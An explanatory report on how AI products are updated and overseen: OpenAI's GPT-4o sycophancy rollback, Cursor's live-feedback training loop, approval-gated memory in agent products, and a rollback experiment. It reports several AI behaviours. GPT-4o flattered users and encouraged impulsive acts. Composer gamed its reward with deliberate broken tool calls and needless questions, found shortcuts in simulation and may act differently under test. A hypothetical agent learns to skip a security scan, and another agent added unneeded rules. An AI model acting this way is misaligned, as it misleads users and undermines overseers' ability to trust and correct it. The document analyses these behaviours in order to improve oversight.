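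The full release exposed the fault quickly because users compared examples in public. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima describes a user who asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live. ChatGPT told them they might be closer to that than they realised. These exchanges were partly jokes, but OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

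### How OpenAI undid the update

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt (its standing instructions), which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday the company began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new faults. By late Tuesday every user was back on the older model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

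The standing instructions may have contributed to the flattery as well. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them from ChatGPT before and after the rollback. In his copy, the earlier instructions told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". If the copy is genuine, OpenAI was fixing faults in both the instructions and the model's weights, and only the instructions could be corrected in a few hours.

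OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG, which was also sycophantic. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had written were too sycophantic. In March, he and other company leaders had received many strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG anyway because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

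OpenAI went back to the most recent earlier version instead of one known to be free of sycophancy. It had no test for sycophancy, so it had no measurements showing how far back it needed to go. An A/B test compares a new version only with the one in service, so it would not have revealed flattery that had built up over several updates. Restoring old weights also does not remove everything a system has picked up in the meantime, such as memories it saved over that weekend.

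GG or its successors stayed in general use until August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering model. After strong objections from users, the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it in February 2026. By then a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. New York Times reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not prove that the chatbot was the cause, and nobody has traced them to the few days in April when HH was in service. However, they suggest that GG, the version OpenAI restored in April, needed review as urgently as HH.

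### The promised changes and the evidence since

In its two explanations, OpenAI promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- approve each model's behaviour explicitly, and block a launch over personality, reliability, deception or hallucination even when A/B results are good;
- give more weight to expert testers;
- let volunteers try some versions in an "alpha" phase before launch;
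- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, including tests of whether models follow the Model Spec;
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training on feedback;
- announce even subtle updates, and list their known limitations.

OpenAI now measures sycophancy. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company says that GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. Outside the company, a team from City University of New York and King's College London reported that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possibly delusional beliefs. These findings don't show how much of the improvement came from the release tests and how much from training.

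OpenAI has at least partly kept its promise to announce small changes. Its *Model Release Notes* for 28 May 2026 describe an update that made GPT-5.5 Instant's responses easier to read and use fewer bullet points, a kind of change OpenAI had not announced in advance a year earlier. OpenAI also warned users in the entry that they would lose a feature, but it listed no known limitations of the new style. In August 2026 it revised the Model Spec to clarify how a model should respond when a user's question rests on a false premise, which gives testers a more exact standard.

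Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether a tester's warning can now stop a launch, because an update that OpenAI rejects internally may never become public. OpenAI promised an alpha phase only in "some cases", so a release without one is weak evidence that it broke the promise.

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had changed how it used users' ratings and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It did not publish the new weightings, and commercial pressure to please users continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That winter Altman asked for "better use of user signals" in a memo that the Wall Street Journal obtained. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* takes this to mean that OpenAI was again putting engagement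 first, even if that meant more sycophancy. Altman's phrase is too vague to establish that, since a company can train on ratings and still block a model that flatters people.

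## Cursor's five-hour training cycle on live user feedback

Most developers of large language models release a new version every few months. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, described a process that can release a new version every five hours if it passes automated tests.

The process trains Composer, Cursor's own model, which reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a form of reinforcement learning in which the rewards come from customers at work instead of from exercises. It runs in a cycle:

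1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to customers who use Auto, a setting that chooses a model for them.
2. The editor records how customers respond, and the company collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. The company converts the responses into rewards.
4. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights to earn more reward, which produces a candidate.
5. It runs the candidate through its evaluation suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
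6. If it finds no significant regression, meaning that the candidate is not clearly worse than its predecessor, it deploys the candidate and starts again.

Cursor may have changed this process since. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed its editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Composer learns most of its skills before live training, in simulated coding environments. Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer quite closely but finds it much harder to simulate the person who gives the instructions and judges the result. Live training avoids that problem by using real users, but it can't replace simulation. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback.

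### How many versions a reviewer would face

Cursor can produce a candidate model every five hours, which is 4.8 a day or about 34 during a week-long review. Five hours is the fastest pace the company reports, so the usual number may be lower.

Cursor had already run a faster cycle on a smaller model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that deploying a new version and gathering enough user responses for another round of training took 1.5 to 2 hours. That allows 12 to 16 versions a day, or 84 to 112 during a week-long review. The comparison with Composer is loose, because Composer's five hours also cover training and evaluation, and the Tab researchers do not describe a test between training and rollout.

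Tab can have a faster training cycle because it handles over 400 million requests a day and users respond quickly to each suggestion, whereas a user's reaction to a Composer edit may take up to an hour. Cassano says Cursor was trying to shorten Composer's cycle to make training more stable, but will have to lengthen it as the model takes on longer tasks. Even a cycle of a day or two would be too short for a careful human review.

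### What the automated gate tests

CursorBench consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. According to *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026), the company keeps the instructions as short and vague as real ones, and AI graders score the results. The main score is the share of tasks that a model solves correctly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 61.3% for Composer 2 and 44.2% for its predecessor, Composer 1.5.

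The report also describes five narrower evaluations, which test how the model responds to ambiguous requests, whether it follows instructions, whether it avoids making edits when a user has only asked a question, how good its code and comments are, and how it handles interruptions. Each runs the candidate inside a fixed copy of the software customers use, so the candidate has the same tools as it would in service.

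A gate that has to finish within a five-hour cycle can use only existing tests that software can grade. It must also allow for chance. On a hypothetical 500-task benchmark, the score of a model that solves about 61% of tasks would vary by roughly 2.2 points between runs. A gate that blocked every candidate scoring slightly below its predecessor would reject many good ones, while a more tolerant gate would let some slightly worse models through. Cursor averages scores over several runs of its benchmark, which reduces this variation, but it has not published how large a drop it counts as significant.

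Jain acknowledges that offline tests miss some regressions, for example when a grader accepts the agent's work but developers find the agent worse to use. Cursor therefore also compares versions on live traffic, so some customers use a version before the company knows how well it works.

### Why delay spoils the data

Cursor's main argument for speed concerns the data. A model's policy is how it chooses what to do in each situation. Data are on-policy if they come from the version of the model about to be trained, and off-policy otherwise.

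Reinforcement learning of this kind relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇log π_θ(a | s)]

Here J(θ) is the average reward earned by a model with weights θ, s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model does, R is the reward for doing it, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model does a in state s. The left side gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. A developer can estimate the right side by averaging over recorded interactions, but only if the model with weights θ produced them. After an adjustment, nobody knows how users will react to the new model until they try it.

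Suppose a model's explanations average 300 words and users prefer the shorter ones. Training brings the average down to 200. If the developer trains on the same records again, the average may fall to 100, although the records contain few explanations that short and little evidence of whether users would like them. Jackson and colleagues describe this risk as over-optimising a behaviour past the point where it helps.

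If each update needs a week of review, customers keep using the previous version while reviewers study the candidate, so all new data come from that previous version. The developer can keep training the candidate on those data, which become less relevant with every step. Or it can wait and take one step a week, using data from the version it is updating. That keeps the data on-policy but allows 52 steps a year instead of up to 1,752. The larger weekly batch makes each step more accurate, but the developer does not learn how users would respond to the intermediate versions that a five-hour cycle would have produced.

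Slow review delays the benefit to users and also slows the learning itself. The slower learning is the clearest drawback of review that any company training on live use has described, but Cursor has not published a measurement of it. Some staleness is evidently tolerable. In Composer's simulated training, where a step takes five to fifteen minutes, the system starts new exercises before the model has learned from the old ones. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplies part of the infrastructure, told Sequoia Capital that this loses perhaps a few percent in quality, and that keeping the processors busy more than makes up for it. A week's delay would be hundreds of times longer than one of those steps.

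A developer could keep the fast loop by having volunteers or staff use the continually updated model and supply fresh data. Most customers would receive only snapshots that had been reviewed. But a group a tenth the size of the full user base would need ten times as long to fill the same batch.

### Noisy rewards and large batches

Jackson and colleagues found that live rewards are noisy even with on-policy data, and that training needs large batches to make progress. Dzhulgakov explains that in a simulation, a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, which removes the effect of the task's difficulty. A customer makes a request only once, so a complaint may mean that the model did badly or that the request was impossible, and only an average over many customers can separate the two.

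The gains that Cursor reports are small enough to show how much data this takes. After an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the company published three changes:

| What Cursor measured | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the customer's code | +2.28% |
| The customer sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Suppose that 10% of customers normally send a dissatisfied follow-up and that the reported fall is relative, so the new rate is 9.69%. For that difference to be twice its random error, a company needs about 72,000 interactions in each group. Halving the effect would quadruple that number. Cursor must therefore collect many interactions into one candidate regardless of its views on safety, so batching adds little burden, but waiting for reviewers conflicts with its method.

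These are the company's own figures, published without sample sizes, margins of error or the length of the test. Cassano declined to describe Composer's reward, but Daily Dose of Data Science, a teaching site, says it might include signals such as kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups. If so, two of the three measurements use the same signals as the training, much as OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train GPT-4o and to test it. An improvement in those two would show that training had worked as designed, but not that the code was better in ways customers don't notice.

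### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work, and Cursor's engineers describe both.

To edit a file or run a command, Composer issues a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the editor carries out. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to issue broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it never received a penalty for them. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, an honest attempt with probability p of success earns 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half. A discarded example earns 0, so breaking the call is better on those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

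Similar arithmetic is useful in training the Tab model. In the simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion that users accept with probability p then has an average reward of p − 0.25, so the model learns to show nothing when p is below 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly dropped the unwanted ones. The option to show nothing suits Tab because its suggestions are unrequested guesses that interrupt people. Composer's users have asked for something, so a way to avoid the penalty for failing lets the model leave their requests undone.

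Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage asking too often. Without a change to the reward, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

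Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring caught the needless questions, but they do not say how they discovered the broken tool calls. They do not credit either discovery to the evaluations that candidates pass before deployment. Training reinforces a behaviour only after it has appeared in live use, so customers must have encountered both problems before Cursor corrected them.

The tests were unlikely to expose the broken tool calls, because Composer made them on tasks it would probably have failed anyway, and a benchmark gives a failed task the same score however the model fails. Needless questions should lower a CursorBench score, but a test that rewards the model for not making edits could favour them. A gate that compares each candidate only with its predecessor can also pass a long series of small declines.

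Cursor argues that live training makes cheating harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but customers trying to get work done complain, so each exploit effectively becomes a bug report. This argument is reasonable for broken tool calls, which leave the customer with nothing. It is weaker when customers like the fault, as many liked GPT-4o's flattery, or can't see it. Code with a hidden security hole may stay in a project as long as sound code does. Complaints also arrive after deployment, so they limit how long a fault lasts but don't prevent it.

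Composer also kept finding shortcuts in simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one, it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted code had looked like. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing component. AI monitoring agents helped Cursor find both shortcuts, and no customer's work was at stake.

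Cassano adds that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in each. This weakens any test that runs in a simulation, including CursorBench, which uses the same infrastructure as Composer's simulated training. A candidate model could have learned tricks in that training that raise its test score without helping customers.

### Gaps in Cursor's account

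Neither the description of the loop nor the technical report on Composer 2 lists a test of values. A coding agent needs values as well as skill. It should refuse to write malware, stay within its permissions, and admit when its code fails a test. The evaluation of instruction-following covers part of this. Cursor also trains continually on one specialist subject, and this kind of training eroded safe behaviour in the *SafeAnchor* experiments. Some researchers propose adding character training to each cycle, but that would not replace a test of values.

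The account also does not mention comparing new versions with one from weeks or months earlier. Such a comparison takes some planning, because Cursor revises CursorBench every few months. When Cursor introduced harder problems in May 2026, Jain's article gained a warning to compare scores only within one version of the benchmark. To measure drift since February, Cursor would have to keep February's checkpoint and run it on the current benchmark.

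Rollback is missing too, though Cursor probably has the means to do it. Cursor sends its servers only the weights that have changed, and Dzhulgakov says the servers pause for about 30 seconds to load them. If Cursor keeps old checkpoints, it could restore one far faster than OpenAI restored GPT-4o's predecessor, which took about a day. But restoring old weights would not have fixed either exploit for long, because Composer would have learned the same trick again from the same reward within a few cycles. Cursor had to fix the reward first.

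Jackson and colleagues also don't say whether a person approves each candidate, what share of customers receives it first, or how many candidates the gate has rejected. Their blog post is only a seven-minute read, so these omissions are weak evidence that Cursor lacks such safeguards. But without a rejection count, outsiders can't tell whether the gate has stopped many candidates or none, so they can't judge it by its record.

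### A method that can wait

Other companies learn from live use without such a short cycle. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses product feedback to decide what to change in each new training run. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Tencent Cloud trains CodeBuddy, an assistant that suggests code to fill the gap at the programmer's cursor, directly on what programmers write.

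After each suggestion, the system tracks that part of the code until the programmer moves on. The code left there becomes the answer the model should have given, whether the programmer accepted, corrected or ignored the suggestion. A language model trims this code to a sensible length, and another check removes invalid code, passwords, personal information and malicious patterns. The team trained mainly on a fixed set of 50,000 such examples and adjusted the mix using offline tests and A/B tests.

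By Tencent Cloud's own figures, the share of suggestions its staff accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. The team kept improving its data selection method during that time, so the gain can't be attributed to longer deployment alone.

Echo avoids much of Cursor's problem with stale data because it teaches the model to reproduce a person's final answer. That answer remains a reasonable target even if an older version of the model made the original suggestion, so a two-week review should do little harm beyond delaying the update by two weeks. Dong and colleagues do not test this, but their results support learning from staff before releasing snapshots to customers, because a model trained on data from Tencent Cloud's developers raised acceptance among outside users from 25.0% to 37.6%.

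The method works only where the user ends up with a correct answer for the model to copy. For tasks that last days or weeks, the team expects to struggle to tell which of the model's suggestions contributed to the result. Programmers also keep quick fixes when they are short of time, and the model learns those as correct answers. The automated checks can reject code that is invalid or contains a password, but the team has not yet built one that reliably recognises a quick fix that works.

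## Memory changes that wait for approval in Claude, Gemini CLI and other agent products

Cursor's training loop changes weights that all its customers share, but most products that learn from use do so by writing text files. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 14 coding products in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* and found none that publicly documents updating its deployed model's weights from a customer's own code. Eleven change only memories, skills and similar resources. A skill is a written procedure that an agent can follow when a task calls for it.

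Text is easier to review than weights, and some products hold memory changes for approval. In both of Anthropic's agent products, however, an agent's ordinary notes take effect without approval unless someone changes the default.

### From a session to a memory entry

Claude Managed Agents is a service for companies that build agents on Anthropic's models. Each session (one run of an agent) starts with no record of earlier ones unless the developer attaches a memory store. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the store appears to the agent as a folder of text documents, and the service adds a short description of the folder to the agent's standing instructions. The agent reads and edits the documents with the same tools it uses for any other file.

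Suppose a user tells an agent to indent code with two spaces instead of tabs, and the agent saves a note about it. In a new session a week later, the agent finds the notes folder mentioned in its instructions, opens the note and uses two spaces. A language model's output depends on its weights and the text it is given, so the note changes the agent's behaviour without changing the weights. A note can also change the agent's values by telling it when to ask permission or which requests to refuse.

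Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, keeps a folder of notes for each project, with an index file. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, at the start of every conversation, and opens the other notes when it needs them. A line in the index can therefore affect every session in the project, as a standing instruction would. Anthropic warns that Claude treats memory as context, not as enforced configuration, so a user who must prevent an action has to block it with a hook, a command that runs regardless of what the model decides.

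### Versions, rollback and read-only stores

In Managed Agents, every change to a memory entry creates a version that nobody can edit afterwards. The log shows which agent and session each entry came from, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. A developer can still remove a leaked password from an old version while keeping the record of who made the change and when.

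The service has no dedicated restore command, so a developer rolls back an entry by retrieving the old version and writing its text into the store again. Anthropic may delete versions after 30 days, although it always keeps the recent versions of entries still in use. If an entry changes often and someone notices a problem after six weeks, the last good version may be gone unless the developer exported it. Rolling back an entry also doesn't undo work the agent did while relying on it, and a change the operator has undone in one place can remain in other memory.

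These tools help a developer find and reverse a bad update after it has taken effect. By default, sessions can write to any store attached to them, and sessions that share a store see each other's changes. For stricter control, a developer can give sessions read-only access. The filesystem then rejects any write, so the protection does not depend on the model following an instruction. A session can use up to eight stores, so a company might give its agents a read-only store for the whole organisation and a writable one for each user. A bad lesson from one user's sessions would then affect only that user.

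### Dreaming

Agents that write notes as they work accumulate duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises memory. The announcement offers developers a choice between letting it update memory automatically and reviewing changes before they take effect. The developer documentation, Anthropic's *Dreams*, sets out the steps:

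1. The developer chooses an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions, and may add instructions, such as to focus on coding style.
2. The service copies the store, and a Claude model reads the sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new lessons.
3. After a few minutes to a few hours, the service delivers the result as a second store. The first store does not change.
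4. The developer attaches the new store to future sessions or discards it.

The new store is a candidate, and the sessions used to produce it form a batch. A reviewer can read the whole store through the Claude Console, Anthropic's web interface for developers, or through the programming interface. The reviewer can also follow the run as it happens or read its transcript later. AI Learning, an unofficial course site, describes a Console view that shows what a dream changed. Anthropic's documentation does not mention such a view, and without it a reviewer would have to compare the old and new stores with other tools.

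The documentation also doesn't describe a switch between automatic and reviewed modes. Its sample code attaches the finished store to a new session without an approval step. Scheduling that code makes updates automatic, so developers who want approval have to add it themselves, for instance by making the program wait until a named person approves.

Agents keep writing notes to the old store while someone reviews the new one, so if review takes two days, the new store lacks two days of notes. The developer can recover them by running another dream on the approved store and the missed sessions, but that produces another candidate to review.

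Keeping the old store makes rollback simple, since the developer can attach it again. But Anthropic advises moving sessions to the new store and then archiving or deleting the original. Archiving is permanent, and an archived store can't be attached to new sessions, so developers should wait until they have confirmed that the new store works well. Sessions already running are harder to correct because they keep the store they started with. A developer can attach a store only when a session begins.

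An approval step for dreaming covers only part of what the agent learns if its sessions can still write directly to the shared store. A developer can prevent this by making the shared store read-only for every session. Dreams can still draw lessons from the transcripts, but no lesson reaches the shared store until someone approves the version that contains it.

### Gemini CLI, Claude Code and two other designs

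Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. Its Auto Memory feature requires the user's approval for every change it proposes. According to Google's *Auto Memory*, a background agent reads past sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten user messages. It drafts new or revised skills and changes to memory files, and puts the drafts in an inbox. The agent can't edit active memory, settings or credentials. The user sees the full text of a new skill, or the exact lines that a memory change would add and remove, and accepts or discards the proposal.

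Auto Memory is experimental and off by default. Google instructs the background agent to propose nothing unless the evidence is strong, so many runs leave the inbox empty. Gemini CLI's main agent saves single facts with a separate tool that does not use the inbox.

Claude Code, by contrast, has automatic memory on by default in ordinary local sessions and writes notes without asking first. It shows a message such as "Saved 2 memories" when it does, and the user can run a command to open the files and read, edit or delete them. The notes stay on one machine and apply to one project, which limits the damage a bad one can do. They don't expire, so a mistaken note remains until Claude or the user removes it.

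| Feature | When a change takes effect | What a person can inspect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents, ordinary notes | At once, if the store is writable | Each entry, its versions and the session behind them | Write the old text back |
| Managed Agents, dreaming | When the developer attaches the new store | The new store and a transcript of the run | Attach the old store to new sessions |
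| Gemini CLI Auto Memory | When the user approves it | The proposed lines or the full skill | Edit or remove the file |
| Claude Code automatic memory | When Claude writes it | Plain text files | Edit or delete the file |

Zhou and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot attaches a source citation to each fact it remembers about a code repository, compares the fact with the current code before relying on it, and retires facts that go unused. This works for statements such as "the tests are in this folder", but it is less useful for a lesson about when to ask permission, because the code can't show whether such a lesson is correct.

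Prime Intellect's Prime Agent can revise its own prompts, skills, memory and sub-agent specifications. It records these revisions and lets users roll them back, according to the survey. Zhou and colleagues argue that rollback in such systems should also restore whatever the product built from the faulty version, such as search indexes and saved configurations.

### The formula for a governed update

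The survey puts these designs into one formula:

zₜ₊₁ = Apply(zₜ, ûₜ) if Gate(ûₜ; vₜ, pₜ, ρₜ) = 1

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ otherwise

Here zₜ is the product's lasting state at step t, such as its memory store, and ûₜ is the proposed update. The gate depends on vₜ, which summarises the checks on the update, pₜ, which records where the update came from and who has authority over it, and ρₜ, which sets where the product may use it. If the gate returns 1, the product applies the update. Otherwise, its state doesn't change.

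The gate can be a person, an automatic test, a company policy or a combination. In Auto Memory, the gate returns 1 when the user accepts a proposal. When Claude Code saves a note, the model alone decides, although ρₜ is narrow. For an ordinary note in Managed Agents, the gate depends only on whether the store is writable.

Writing ρₜ separately matters because the same sentence may be safe for one user and dangerous for a whole company. Like Gong and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues want a stricter gate for updates with a wider reach. They also want products to be able to revise, quarantine or retire an update after accepting it. The formula describes a single decision and omits this later monitoring.

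### A harmful lesson from ten sessions

Consider an invented company whose agents publish changes to its website and payment service. Before each release, a security scan checks outside software libraries for known flaws. In ten sessions the scan times out. Each time, the agent asks an engineer, who tells it to go ahead because the change affects only a help page. A dream then reads the ten transcripts and writes:

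*The security scan often times out. Engineers confirm that it is safe to release without it.*

The transcripts support both sentences, but the reason for the engineers' answers is missing. The lesson changes the agent's values as well as its knowledge, because the agent now puts finishing a release ahead of a check.

In automatic mode, the company's code attaches the new store as soon as the dream finishes. The next time the scan times out, the agent reads the entry and releases without asking. If 40 sessions a day use the store and nobody notices for five days, 200 sessions run with the lesson. If the scan times out in 10% of them, and a fifth of those involve the payment service, the company releases four unscanned changes to that service. The agent also no longer asks the questions that might have alerted an engineer.

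The company can reattach the old store, but the ten transcripts still exist, and another dream that includes them may produce the same conclusion. The developer should leave them out of later dreams, or write a corrected entry and instruct later dreams to preserve it. Entries written during the five days may also be based on the bad one. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments by Shang and colleagues in which removing harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because later skills had inherited their errors.

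In review mode, the new store isn't used until a reviewer approves it, so no release is at risk in the meantime, but the reviewer still has to spot the fault. The entry is short, matches what engineers remember and mentions their approval, so someone who reads only the store will probably accept it. A reviewer who opened two or three of the transcripts would see that every case involved a help page, and could then limit the entry to help pages and restore the instruction to ask.

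Checking an entry's sources takes much longer than reading the entry. If a dream changes 40 entries, reading each for 15 seconds takes ten minutes, while spending ten minutes on the sources of each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Mistaken lessons are common enough to justify some checking. In 15 of 60 runs in *Phantom Guardrails*, an experiment that the survey cites, an agent that maintained its own rules added a rule against a violation that had never happened. It did so only when harmless input resembled a familiar rule.

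A behavioural test could catch the fault with less reading. The company would run the agent on a staged payment change in which the scan times out, once with the old memory store and once with the new one. The agent would ask an engineer only with the old store. Somebody has to think of that test in advance, though a company could routinely test every situation in which its agents are supposed to ask. It could also make its release system refuse unscanned changes to the payment service, so that no memory entry could override the rule.

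### What review delays

Harvey, the legal-software firm, reported that its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests with dreaming. Anthropic published the figure without describing the tasks, the number of trials or what Harvey compared. Because a completion rate cannot exceed 100%, the agents must have been completing at most about 17% of the tasks before the rise. Lessons about awkward file types and tools could make a large difference to agents that fail this often, but the figure does not show how much agents that already complete 80% of their tasks would gain.

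Two other customers reported gains from memory without mentioning dreaming. Rakuten said its agents made 97% fewer errors on the first attempt, and Wisedocs said it verified documents 30% faster. Neither account describes a comparison group. Zhou and colleagues list a result with a stated baseline. MemCoder, a research system that learns from a repository's past changes, raised the share of problems solved on a standard coding test from 68.4% to 77.8%.

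None of these figures compares reviewed memory with unreviewed memory, so they don't show what a developer loses by requiring approval. If a company runs a dream every week, one day of review lengthens a lesson's average wait from 3.5 days to 4.5. Review also takes more staff time as the number of changes grows, and if a company cuts that time, its reviewers may approve changes without checking them.

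### How carefully people approve frequent requests

The closest evidence comes from software engineering, where a colleague traditionally reviews a developer's code before it is added to the product. The developer submits the change as a pull request, and the colleague comments on it, approves it or asks for corrections.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output of pull requests with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

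| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Nearly all the extra reviews were therefore approvals with no record of what the reviewer had considered. Reviewers may still have read carefully before approving, but the study suggests that people have a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, which extra requests do not increase.

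The company saw no sudden fall in quality. Developers merged AI-written pull requests at the same rate as others, the share of changes that reversed earlier work declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss undetected defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that growing volume dilutes the share of reversals. The review trends describe one company over time, so they cannot separate the effect of workload from the effects of other changes there.

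Evidence from public projects is mixed on whether AI-assisted code gets less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research software, where someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The typical rate for AI-assisted ones was 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors the researchers call fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use.

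Reviewers who do engage may work harder on AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute over whether people should review AI-generated code at all. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while others insist that a person remain responsible for every change.

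These studies concern code, and approving memory could be easier or harder. A memory entry is usually shorter than a pull request, and an individual using Gemini CLI may see only a few proposals a week. But code usually comes with automated tests that fail when something breaks, whereas a misleading sentence in a memory store produces no error message. Automated checks on memory can also be ineffective. The survey cites a study of EvoMap, a network through which agents share more than 1.5 million resources, which found that over 84% of approved resources had passed quality checks with tests that tested nothing.

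Companies can avoid overloading reviewers by requiring human approval only for changes that affect many people. Notes in one user's own store could take effect at once, with a version history so they can be undone, while changes to a store shared across the company would wait for approval. Reviewers should read the sessions behind any shared entry that stops the agent from asking a question it used to ask or lets it skip a check.

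## An experiment in which restoring an agent's self-description did not restore its behaviour

A developer can restore an old entry in an agent's memory store by writing its text back, and OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery within hours by editing the model's standing instructions. But an agent that has been learning for weeks stores what it has learned in several places, and restoring one leaves the others unchanged. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) of Kamiwaza AI tested such a partial rollback by editing an agent's description of itself, letting the agent gather memories, and then restoring the original description. About two-thirds of the change in its behaviour remained.

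### The set-up and the scores

A self-description is the part of an agent's standing instructions that describes what sort of agent it is. The original told the agent to ask clarifying questions when the stakes were high, make trade-offs explicit, and be open about what it did not know. The edited version told it to give short, decisive answers with as few caveats as possible.

To build up memory, Tallam sent the agent five messages from an imagined team that disliked long analysis. One asked it to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness" in a first response. After each exchange, the agent decided whether to store it. Tallam compared four versions:

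- The control had the original self-description and no memories.
- The edit-only version had the edited self-description and no memories.
- The edit-with-memory version had the edited self-description and the memories it gathered under it.
- The restored version had the original self-description and kept the memories from the edited period.

Each version ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and answered five questions about situations where haste could do damage. They concerned a security patch that might break a large customer's systems, an odd payment request just small enough to avoid a manual check, a possible data breach of unknown size, a contract with a vague clause, and a barely tested fix to live software. The larger GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7 on five scales. One of these, trait strength, measured how far an answer showed the short, decisive style of the edited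 description.

| Scale | Control | Edit only | Edit with memory | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait strength | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Bias towards action | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Thoroughness | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Awareness of uncertainty | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Match with current self-description | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 |

Trait strength rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the edit and fell only to 5.4 when Tallam restored the original description. The share of the shift that remained was

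(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

A share of 0 would mean that restoring the description had restored the behaviour, and a share of 1 would mean that it had made no difference. The same calculation gives 0.65 for bias towards action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, so on those last two scales the agent had recovered almost none of the caution its restored instructions described.

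### How far the result can be trusted

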